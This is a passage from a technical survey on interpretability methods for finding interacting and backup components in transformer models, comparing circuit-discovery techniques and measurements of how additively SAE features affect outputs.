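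The surrogates may explain part of that difference. At the depth used for the comparison, the KANs had a median R² of about 0.99 for the first kind of transformer and 0.85 to 0.88 for the plain one. A less accurate surrogate can have the wrong second derivatives even where the model has the expected interactions.

This approach is also unsuitable for finding backups because it relies on small changes. A backup pair's derivatives can all be close to zero in the intact state, as with the two attention scores in the softmax example. The surrogate can then predict the effects of small changes perfectly and still miss the backup.

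### Which joint effects do random masks catch?

Coalitions that remove many parts at once don't have this problem. In 5,000 random coalitions with half the parts active, both members of a given backup pair are missing in about 1,250, even if no one suspects they are related. A tree can also find the pair one step at a time. If the output is A OR B, it averages 1 when A is active and 1/2 when A isn't, so splitting on A improves the prediction, and then splitting on B makes it exact.

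Random coalitions also reveal the backups in the earlier example, where A and B can each supply a signal that C needs. Noising and denoising A both gave zero, but A's Fourier coefficient is −1/4. It is nonzero because removing A lowers the output by 2 in the quarter of cases where B is missing and C is active.

An XOR is harder for trees. Splitting the data on A alone doesn't improve the prediction, since the average output is 1/2 either way, so a tree splits on A only if chance variation in the sample favours it. With hundreds of trees, this may happen often enough to find an XOR of two heads among 96. For an XOR of five parts, a tree would need to make four splits in a row that don't improve the prediction before the fifth one did. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with ten such groups that boosted trees perform poorly on them. But an XOR is the simplest case for SPEX, because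 it has only one coefficient apart from the constant.

A real network is unlikely to contain a perfect XOR. If the output is 1 with A alone, 0.8 with B alone, and 0 with both or neither, the single-feature coefficients are −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, and the pair's coefficient is −0.45. The hierarchy assumption then holds in principle, but the single-feature coefficients that a tree has to follow to find the interaction are nine times smaller than the pair's.

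For pairs, researchers can avoid the assumption. The 96 heads in the Llama experiment form 4,560 pairs, so a LASSO regression with a term for every head and every pair has 4,657 coefficients. Fitting them is feasible with 5,000 runs if most coefficients are close to zero, and it doesn't require single heads to show any effect. Triples would add 142,880 terms.

Large groups of backups are difficult for every method here. If any one of k parts is enough, the output falls only when all k are missing, which happens in one of every 2^k random coalitions. For ten parts, that is about 5 of 5,000 coalitions. The Fourier transform of a ten-part group also has 1,023 nonconstant coefficients of equal size, so it is neither sparse nor low in degree, even though the group is easy to describe in words.

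Removing half of a model can also hide a backup pair by breaking the components that use its signal. Suppose the pair matters only while eight other components are active. With half the components removed at random, only about 5 of 5,000 coalitions lack both members of the pair but keep all eight other components. Removing 20% instead raises this to about 34. Sampling all coalition sizes equally often, as ProxySHAP does by default, gives about 10. Trees can learn from any of these samples, but SPEX's decoding works only with its own coalitions, in which each component is active about half the time. A researcher looking for backups inside a larger circuit would therefore do better to remove a modest share of the components at random and include every layer where a backup might be.

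## Can circuit discovery find backups and jointly acting components?

A surrogate predicts how a model will respond when parts are missing. Researchers often want a more compact description called a circuit, which lists the components that carry out a behaviour. The usual methods for finding circuits score components or connections one at a time, so they tend to leave out backups. Several newer methods account for joint effects, but they differ in what the researcher must already know and which joint effects they can find.

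### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues search for edges, the connections between components. They treat each component that receives input as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER, which sums its inputs. Noising one input at a time finds every input to an AND gate but can miss every input to an OR gate, because the other inputs keep the gate on. Denoising does the reverse, and either test finds every input to an ADDER.

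Some methods find one input of an OR even with noising. ACDC, a 2023 method, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. Once it removes one of an OR's two inputs, the other becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep while penalising large circuits. It also keeps one input, because a second would make the circuit larger without improving it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place, so it finds neither input. Chen and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on a toy transformer with two heads. Which input ACDC kept depended on the order of its tests, and which one EdgePruning kept depended on its random starting values.

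A circuit with one input to an OR can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. But removing that circuit doesn't destroy the behaviour, because the other input still works. The two goals therefore require different edges:

| Goal | Inputs needed from each AND | From each OR | From each ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour with the circuit alone | all | one | all |
| Destroy the behaviour by removing the circuit | one | all | all |

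To find all the inputs, Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising and combine the results, which roughly doubles the computation. They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, especially with EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two runs differed on average by about 90 fewer edges with EdgePruning and 22 fewer with ACDC.

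With ACDC and EdgePruning, the combination hardly changed faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, but their theory predicts this result, because a circuit needs only one input per OR to be faithful.

Comparing the two tests also classifies the edges. Edges found only by noising are labeled AND, those found only by denoising are labeled OR, and those found by both are labeled ADDER. On the IOI task, AND inputs usually came from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head required input from both duplicate token and previous token heads. OR inputs almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This pattern is expected if the labels are roughly correct.

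However, the labels can't show how common each type of gate is. Chen and colleagues assume that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of edges, which means each circuit has the same number of edges that the other lacks. The method therefore finds as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model contains. An XOR would also be labeled an ADDER, because both tests detect its inputs.

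Combining noising and denoising doesn't help when an OR feeds an AND. In the earlier example, A and B can each supply a signal that C needs, and both tests give zero for A. A method that scores each edge with the others in place would miss both A and B. ACDC would keep only the one it tests second.

### Removing the known circuit first

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from components that the researcher already knows. It removes this primary set, S, and looks for other components whose ablation now has a larger effect. The score for a component u is

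$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(\delta) = \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2.$$

Here δ_u is the change in the logits from ablating u in the intact model, and δ_{u|S} is the change from ablating u after S has been removed. The function 𝓔 measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability p_i in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so 𝓔 ignores such shifts. The score averages 𝓔 over prompts.

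Before 𝓔 is applied, the difference between the two changes equals the sum of all interactions of any order between u and members of S. CoAx therefore measures this sum without testing every subset of S. It needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

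Gong and colleagues prove that the second condition, with S removed, can be necessary. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed, and b is a backup's activation. Another component, n, has the same activation as the backup but does not affect the output.

| | Backup b | Irrelevant n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
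| Loss from ablation in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablation with the primary set removed | 1 | 0 |

Any score based only on the first three rows must give b and n the same value. A more accurate gradient or ablation wouldn't help, because the values in those rows are already exact.

The proof applies to scores that describe one component at a time. Measuring pairs of components in the intact model can sometimes reveal what those scores miss. In this example, the mixed second derivative is −1 for q and b and 0 for q and n. Real backups also tend to be partly active, which gives other measurements some activity to detect.

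On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and tested whether CoAx ranked the eight documented backups above other heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
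| Size of ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, change after removal | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| CoAx with a ratio instead of a difference | 0.984 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name, intact model | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, since attribution patching does almost as well as CoAx when it makes the same comparison. The last two rows show that researchers can also find these backups without ablating anything if they already know the name movers or which attention pattern to look for. The often-quoted gap between 0.941 and 0.665 is therefore an improvement over attribution and ablation scores, but not over every measurement that can be made on the intact model.

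Despite CoAx's high AUC, only four of its top eight heads are documented backups, and six of its top 20 are. Some of the other highly ranked heads may also compensate, since the eight documented backups aren't necessarily the only ones. Gong and colleagues also built a second list of five weakly active heads that resemble name movers, without ablating the name movers. CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

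A control shows that CoAx responds to the particular heads removed, not just to damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 sets most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74, but leaving out one or two name movers did no harm.

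The evidence that CoAx identifies a complete backup group is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with CoAx's top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences after these two removals were 0.99 apart on average, versus 1.24 when eight random heads replaced CoAx's. A gap of 0.99 isn't a close match when the intact model's logit difference is 2.57, although the full output probabilities matched better.

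They also measured the gap between how a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding CoAx's heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. But choosing heads by the size of their effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those eight heads was a documented backup. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a method found the right heads.

### Does CoAx work beyond GPT-2 small?

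Gong and colleagues also tested CoAx on eight other models, using repeated sequences of random tokens, but had no documented backups to check its choices against. In every model, ablating the ten heads that CoAx chose together with the four main induction heads did more damage than ablating ten random heads with the same four. The next table compares CoAx with other ways of choosing the ten heads, showing the damage from each choice divided by the damage from random heads.

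| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | Attribution patching with GradDrop | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
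| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

CoAx beats each of the other three methods in only five of the eight models, even though those three choose heads using only the intact model. The heads that matter after the main induction heads are removed may often be ones that already mattered in the intact model, in which case CoAx has no special advantage.

A more direct test measured how well CoAx's scores predict each head's contribution to the repair. The researchers ablated a primary set, held one other head at its output from the intact model, and measured the further loss. The rank correlation between this loss and CoAx's scores was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the scores contain a real signal but predict little about individual heads.

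### Searching for sets without a known circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, to find circuits when the primary set is unknown. It builds on an idea from the study of causation. In the two-assassin example, if we stipulate that the second assassin never fires, the dictator's death depends on the first. A variable held fixed in this way is called a witness.

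In a network, the witnesses are later components that the researcher holds at their values from the starting run so that they can't compensate. For noising a set M with witnesses W, the effect is

$$\text{NIE}(M; W) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

Averaging this over many choices of M and W gives the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). WISE can expose a backup either when M includes both the main component and its backup, so that noising removes both, or when W includes the backup and stops it from responding.

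JuntaLearner doesn't calculate this average for every head. It learns which heads belong in damaging sets:

1. It gives every head the same initial chance of selection.
2. It draws several sets of heads, patches each set and measures the damage.
3. It uses gradients to raise the chances of heads that increase the damage.
4. It repeats this with smaller and smaller sets.
5. It ranks the heads by their gradients over the whole run, limiting the influence of any single step.

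The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can reveal joint damage, and small sets help show which heads caused it. The top heads in the final ranking then form circuits of any size.

Training time depends on the number of training steps, not on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. But on the two smaller models, GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was 2 to 8 times slower than noising every head.

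### Measuring removal as well as faithfulness

Faithfulness doesn't reveal backups outside a circuit, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a measure of necessity, which they call kill. Let Y(C) be the average logit difference after patching the heads in circuit C, and let N be the set of all heads. Then

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)}{Y(\varnothing)-Y(N)}, \qquad \text{Net}(C) = \min\{1,\text{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max\{0,\text{Kill}_j(C)\}.$$

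The kill score is 1 when patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. The net score subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. If patching a circuit destroys performance on the target task but also halves performance on the others, the circuit's net score is 0.5. The net score is useful because general-purpose heads can have high kill scores on many tasks. In Qwen3, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods' kill scores on four of five tasks but had negative net scores on three of them.

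Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare whole rankings by averaging each measure over circuits of different sizes. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) spaces the sizes logarithmically, so going from 5 to 10 heads counts as much as going from 10 to 20. This rewards rankings that put the important heads first. CRS also caps scores at 1, so circuits get no extra credit for performing better than the full model.

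The next table shows the average CRS over five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. MAttr is another 2026 method that learns a ranking, but it patches everything outside the circuit instead of the circuit itself.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
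| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

(The rows for noising, EAP and EAP-IG rank heads by signed scores, which worked better on average than ignoring the sign.)

The tuned version uses the best of many settings for each task and measure, chosen by the same scores shown in the table, so the default is a fairer comparison. On average, the default only ties with noising each head separately. In GPT-2 small, its scores are also within a few hundredths of EAP's on nearly every task and measure. Its clearest success is in Llama, where it beats the attribution methods on all three measures and takes far less time than exact noising.

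This advantage is surprisingly small for a method that accounts for interactions. Interactions may rarely change which heads should rank near the top, or the method may not use them fully. None of the three default settings holds any witnesses fixed, so the default results depend entirely on sampling sets. In Qwen3, settings with witnesses gave the highest net scores on all five tasks, but holding every eligible witness tended to reduce both kill and faithfulness.

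Vaidyanathan and colleagues see the benefit of starting with large sets as the clearest sign that joint effects matter. In a statistical model of their training runs, starting with large sets and shrinking them has an estimated benefit over using single heads on all three measures in all three models. The consistent direction is encouraging, but each estimate is only 0.4 to 0.9 times its standard deviation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

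They also ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on each of twelve combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark. It scored higher overall than MAttr on kill and net, and higher than noising each component separately on all three measures. The comparison with MAttr on faithfulness depends on how the results are summarised. MAttr does better on CRS and on the area under the faithfulness curve. JuntaLearner does much better when the summary penalises circuits that outperform the full model, with a total of 9.1 across the twelve combinations, compared with 1.0 for MAttr. These differences fit the methods' aims, because MAttr learns to preserve the behaviour with a small circuit and JuntaLearner learns to destroy it.

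### Rescuing features near the cutoff

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) addresses how to choose which cross-layer transcoder features are worth explaining. These features can write to several later layers. On a typical prompt, 4,188 features are active in Llama-3.2-1B, and having a language model explain and check all of them would cost about $98. Keeping only 100 reduces the cost to at most $2.35.

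Their basic method ranks features by a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. A second version, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features near the cutoff. It tests each one with eight features sampled from those already safely above the cutoff, and calculates

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}),$$

where M is how much of the behaviour the given features recover. A positive median raises the feature's rank, but a negative one doesn't lower it. Because the method adds features instead of removing them, a positive result suggests an AND and a negative one suggests redundancy. FAP-Synergy therefore rewards features that work together, but gives no extra credit to backups.

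In one example, a feature in the first layer of Llama responds to tokens that begin with J, such as "Jacob". It fell just below the cutoff, but FAP-Synergy kept it because of its positive interactions with other features. One of these, with a synergy of 0.156, detects given names in a later layer. Chen, He and Mesgarani suggest that the spelling cue strengthens the name detector. The J feature also had an interaction of −0.375 with a feature that specifically detects "Jacob", which suggests that the two overlap. FAP-Synergy counts only positive interactions, so it doesn't take this overlap into account.

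The researchers tested the method by comparing the output probabilities of the reduced and original models. The table gives the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Task and model | 50 features, gradient only | 50 features, with synergy | 100 features, gradient only | 100 features, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
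| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Docstrings, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Docstrings, Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On the IOI task, 50 features chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen by gradients alone. The advantage almost disappeared at 100 features and was no more than 0.01 at 200. Patching features one at a time did slightly better than FAP-Synergy on this task in Gemma with 50 features (0.81), but it needed more than 4,000 runs per prompt. Even with synergy, the 50 features recovered only about a third of the logit difference, so they are far from complete circuits.

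### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What the researcher must supply | Joint effects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noising and denoising combined | Clean and corrupted prompts, and matching circuit sizes | Backups whose signal also needs another component |
| CoAx | A primary set | Components that depend on the primary set, and backups that have other backups |
| JuntaLearner | Clean and corrupted prompts with known answers, and a schedule of set sizes | Large groups of backups |
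| FAP-Synergy | Clean and corrupted prompts, and a trained transcoder | Backups, groups of three or more, and features far below the cutoff |

CoAx can miss backups when three components can each do the whole job. If the primary set contains only one of them, removing either of the others as well has no effect, because one always remains. The researcher would have to add a second component to the primary set before CoAx could detect the third. CoAx also measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a head that does more harm after the primary set is removed can look like a backup.

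JuntaLearner has difficulty with large groups because the sets it samples rarely contain every member. A set initially contains 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so a given pair appears together in about one of every 54 sets, and a given group of four in about one of every 3,500. If any one of the four is enough for the behaviour, only those rare sets show the joint damage. Gradients can help the search find the last member of the group, but only once a set contains the other three. The final ranking doesn't show which heads back each other up.

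FAP-Synergy has a similar problem with features that have no effect alone. A and B from the earlier example can have gradient scores of zero, which would place them well below the cutoff. FAP-Synergy would then never test them, even though each has a synergy of 2 with C, which would be enough to rescue them. The method is better suited to features with weak individual effects than to features that matter only in combination.

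JuntaLearner and CoAx could also be combined, though neither paper tests this. The heads JuntaLearner ranks highest could serve as CoAx's primary set, and CoAx could then identify which other heads take over when those are removed. The researcher should probably start with only the few heads whose roles are clearest, because CoAx is sensitive to unrelated heads in the primary set.

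## How often do model behaviours depend on interacting features?

Circuit searches that account for joint effects do only slightly better than searches that don't. One possible reason is that most parts of a model act almost independently. Several researchers have tested whether they do, and the results depend on what they remove and where. When they remove SAE features at a later layer, the sum of single-feature effects typically explains 92% to 98% of the variation in the output. At early layers it explains 68% to 89%, and in one steering experiment it explained only 36%.

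### The additivity residual

The most systematic figures come from Ma and colleagues, who take each prompt's sixteen most active SAE features at one layer and one token position and remove random subsets of them, with each feature having a 50% chance of being kept. They run 384 subsets per prompt, using 256 to fit a model in which every feature has one fixed effect and the other 128 to test its predictions.

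The additivity residual is the share of the output's variation that this model can't predict. It equals 1 − R² for a surrogate that contains only single parts. In terms of the Boolean Fourier coefficients F(T) from the section on estimation, its exact value is

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\sum_{|T|\ge 2} F(T)^2}{\sum_{|T|\ge 1} F(T)^2}.$$

The denominator is the total variance across random subsets, and the numerator is the part that comes from groups of two or more features. A second residual, SAR₂, counts only groups of three or more, so it measures what remains unexplained after adding a term for every pair.

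As a check, the researchers replaced the model's output with a linear function of the activation, for which the residual should be zero. The residual was less than one part in a trillion, so the procedure itself doesn't create interactions.

### How large is a large residual?

Even a pure interaction can score well below 100%. In a two-feature AND, the three nonconstant Fourier coefficients all have size 1/4. Two belong to the single features and one to the pair, so the residual is 1/3. In an AND of k features, all 2^k − 1 nonconstant coefficients are equally large and k of them belong to single features, which gives

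$$\text{SAR}_1 = 1 - \frac{k}{2^k-1}.$$

| Features in the AND | Additivity residual |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 3 | 4/7 (57%) |
| 4 | 11/15 (73%) |
| 5 | 26/31 (84%) |

An OR of k features has the same residual as an AND, so the residual can't distinguish cases where every feature is required from cases where any one is enough. The residual reaches 100% only if no single feature has any effect on average, as in an XOR.

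Independent features dilute the residual further. Suppose fourteen of the sixteen features each add 1 to the output, and the other two are perfect backups that together add 1 if at least one of them is present. Each independent feature contributes 1/4 to the variance. The backup pair contributes 3/16, of which only 1/16 is interaction. The residual is therefore

$$\frac{1/16}{14/4 + 3/16} = \frac{1}{59} \approx 1.7\%.$$

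Replacing more of the independent features with backup pairs raises it slowly:

| Perfect backup pairs among sixteen features | Additivity residual |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 33.3% |

If the sixteen features included four backup pairs, half of the features would have no effect when ablated alone, yet single-feature effects would still explain 91% of the variation across random subsets. An unexplained few percent could equally come from slight curvature spread over all sixteen features, in which case no single ablation would be badly misleading.

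### Six tasks in three models

Ma and colleagues measured the residual on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: repeating a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she" after a short biography, completing factual statements, IOI, and comparing numbers. The output is the difference between two logits for every task except factual statements, where it is the logit of the correct answer. The table gives the median over prompts at the main layer they chose for each model.

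| Task | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Pronouns | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Facts | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| IOI | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Individual prompts can be far from these medians. Two Llama prompts the paper uses as examples of pronoun choice have residuals of 14% and 17%, while one for subject-verb agreement has a residual below 1%.

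In most of these settings, pair terms account for 60% to 90% of the residual. The clearest exception is comparing numbers in Gemma, where they account for only 28%. These shares are probably too low, because estimating the 137 coefficients of a model with all pairs from 256 runs introduces errors. By the usual formula for least squares with random inputs, those errors make up roughly half of what the pair model failed to predict. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples made the predictions worse in all 18 combinations of model and task.

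Single-feature effects are nearly sufficient for ranking subsets of features by their output. The rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs averages 0.978 without pairwise effects and 0.996 with them. But predictions of whether a removal will raise or lower the output are wrong in about 9% of cases without pairwise effects, compared with 5% with them. Such an error could lead a researcher to call a harmful group of features helpful.

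### Early layers and the last layers

The main layers are favourable ones. The next table compares them with the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues sampled, for the tasks measured at all three depths.

| Model and task | Early layer | Main layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, repeating a name | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemma, facts | 17% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemma, IOI | 23% | 4% | 7% |
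| Gemma, comparing numbers | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama, repeating a name | 20% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama, facts | 28% | 8% | 9% |
| Llama, IOI | 22% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 32% | 6% | 21% |

The early and latest layers sampled are 9 and 29 in Gemma, and 8 and 27 in Llama. In Mistral, where the main layer is also the latest one sampled, the early-layer residuals are 13% to 27%.

The paper emphasises that residuals usually fall from the earliest layers to the latest. It notes that Llama's residuals rise near the end, but so do those for three of the four Gemma tasks. In seven of the eight rows, the main layer has the lowest residual of the three layers, so the medians of 2% to 8% come from the depth where features combine most simply.

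High residuals at early layers make sense because more of the model's nonlinear computation still lies ahead. If that is the reason, other ways of dividing up the activation should show the same decline across layers, and in eight of nine comparisons they do. This reasoning doesn't explain the rise at the end, where even less computation remains, and the paper doesn't offer another explanation.

### SAE features compared with arbitrary mixtures

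A low residual could mean that SAEs find units that act independently, or only that the rest of the model is close to linear for those prompts. To test this, Ma and colleagues mixed each prompt's sixteen feature contributions into sixteen new parts, then removed random subsets of these parts instead of the original features. The new parts cover the same directions and have the same total, but each combines several features.

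The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task. The mixtures' residuals were typically about twice as high, but the difference varied widely:

| Model and task | SAE features | Mixtures | Prompts where SAE features do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pronouns | 2.4% | 14.1% | 98% |
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% | 100% |
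| Gemma, IOI | 2.1% | 2.4% | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% | 54% |

(These figures come from 100 prompts per setting, so some differ from the medians for 1,000 prompts.)

This is good evidence that the choice of units matters, but part of the SAE features' advantage may come from concentration. If one feature controls the output, the output takes only two values, and one fixed effect describes them perfectly however nonlinear the rest of the model is. Mixing spreads that feature over many parts, so removing some of them produces intermediate values, which reveal the nonlinearity. A comparison with mixtures that keep one dominant part would show how much of the advantage comes from concentration.

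A more accurate SAE does not necessarily give more additive features. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, a higher additivity residual was correlated with more errors in predicting whether removing features would raise or lower the output (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the task). The SAE's reconstruction error had almost no relation to these errors.

### Adding features instead of removing them

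Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Ma and colleagues took sixteen published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each tied to an SAE feature whose activity correlates with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They added 1,024 different combinations of these directions and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions.

Single effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Testing steering directions separately and then combining the best ones is therefore likely to give unexpected results.

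Several differences from the removal experiments could explain the much higher residual, but this experiment doesn't separate their effects. The researchers added each direction at a different layer, between 12 and 30, so an early addition changed the activations that later ones acted on. They also added directions whether or not the corresponding features were active. Accuracy changes only when the highest-scoring answer changes, which can make additive effects on the logits look like interactions.

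The exact value is also uncertain. With sixteen directions but only 384 sampled combinations, the residual was 78% instead of 64%. With six directions it was 26%, and with twenty it was 79%. By subject, it ranged from 22% in engineering to 92% in chemistry. Adding pair terms lowered the residual in chemistry from 92% to 57%, but raised it in five of the fourteen subjects, including law (from 77% to 93%). The increases are probably due to overfitting, since there were only 100 questions per subject.

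### What do the sixteen most active features leave out?

The residual excludes interactions between features at different layers or token positions, because all sixteen features are at the same layer and token position.

Features outside the top sixteen are missing too. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 small using IOI prompts and found that 87 features were active on average. The ten most active explained 84% of the variation in the activation, and the twenty most active explained 95%, so the top sixteen probably include most of what the layer represents. But a feature can influence the answer without being among the most active. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of features from six to twenty in Gemma-3 1B, the residual rose from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers, from 5.5% to 6.9% for IOI, and from 2.1% to 3.2% for repeating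 a name. The residual for all active features is probably higher than with twenty.

The most active features may also be unusual. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked features by dominance, their average share of the total activation. A language model was given a description of a feature and asked to order three texts by how strongly they activate it. The model ordered them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. In the median SAE, features in the dominant quarter also had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, which are features that write in almost the same direction.

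Near-duplicates that are active together could raise the residual, because they push the same later computation in the same direction. But near-duplicates may rarely be active together. One pair of features from an SAE for Pythia-160M fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times at the same position. It is therefore unclear whether choosing the most active features overstates or understates interaction. The chosen features do change from prompt to prompt, which matters because the ten features that fire most often overall supply a median of only 7.8% of the activation on each input.

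### Does the single-cell model contain AND gates?

Other studies ablate a few selected features and compare the damage from removing them together with the damage from removing each separately. Of Kendiukhov's measurements on Geneformer, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning the joint damage was less than the sum of the separate damages, and 0.14% were superadditive. These results can't rule out AND gates, because a pure AND also causes subadditive damage. Removing either input already disables it, so removing both does no further damage.

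The size of the effects doesn't rule out gates either. Joint damage averaged 0.59 times the sum of the separate damages for three features and about 0.74 times for two. Independent features would give 1 in both cases, and a pure three-way AND would give 1/3 for all three features and 1/2 for any two. Now suppose that 52% of each feature's effect passes through a three-way AND and the other 48% simply adds. The ratios would then be

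$$\frac{3(0.48)+0.52}{3} \approx 0.65 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2(0.48)+0.52}{2} = 0.74.$$

The measured values are the same for pairs and slightly lower for triplets, so a model with substantial AND gates could produce roughly these results.

Other kinds of model could produce the same result. Each triplet contains one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earliest may act mainly through the later ones. If so, ablating a later feature would add little once the earlier one is gone. The same would happen if the features carried overlapping information.

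The percentages are also weak evidence of how often features interact in general, because they count effects on downstream features from just eight triplets, seven of which group features with the same biological label. The eighth combines DNA repair with cell division, and it produced four of the seven superadditive measurements. Four measurements are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to test more features that researchers wouldn't expect to be related.

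### Two French features and fifteen names

Removing SAE features together can damage a language model more than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are much more active in one language than in nine others. They removed a feature by subtracting the activation's projection onto the feature's direction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

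In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French features together did more damage on French text than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint damage was about equal to that sum in every layer. The two features therefore seem to compensate for each other specifically on French text, although the damage was measured by cross-entropy loss, which can exaggerate superadditive effects. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that such a relationship exists for any language is too strong, because even for French they found it only in some layers.

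Munigety's experiment appears to show much more extensive backup. He identified SAE features that respond to particular names when those names are the correct answer on the IOI task. Removing fifteen of these features together left GPT-2 small correct on 98.4% of prompts and reduced the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33. He concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

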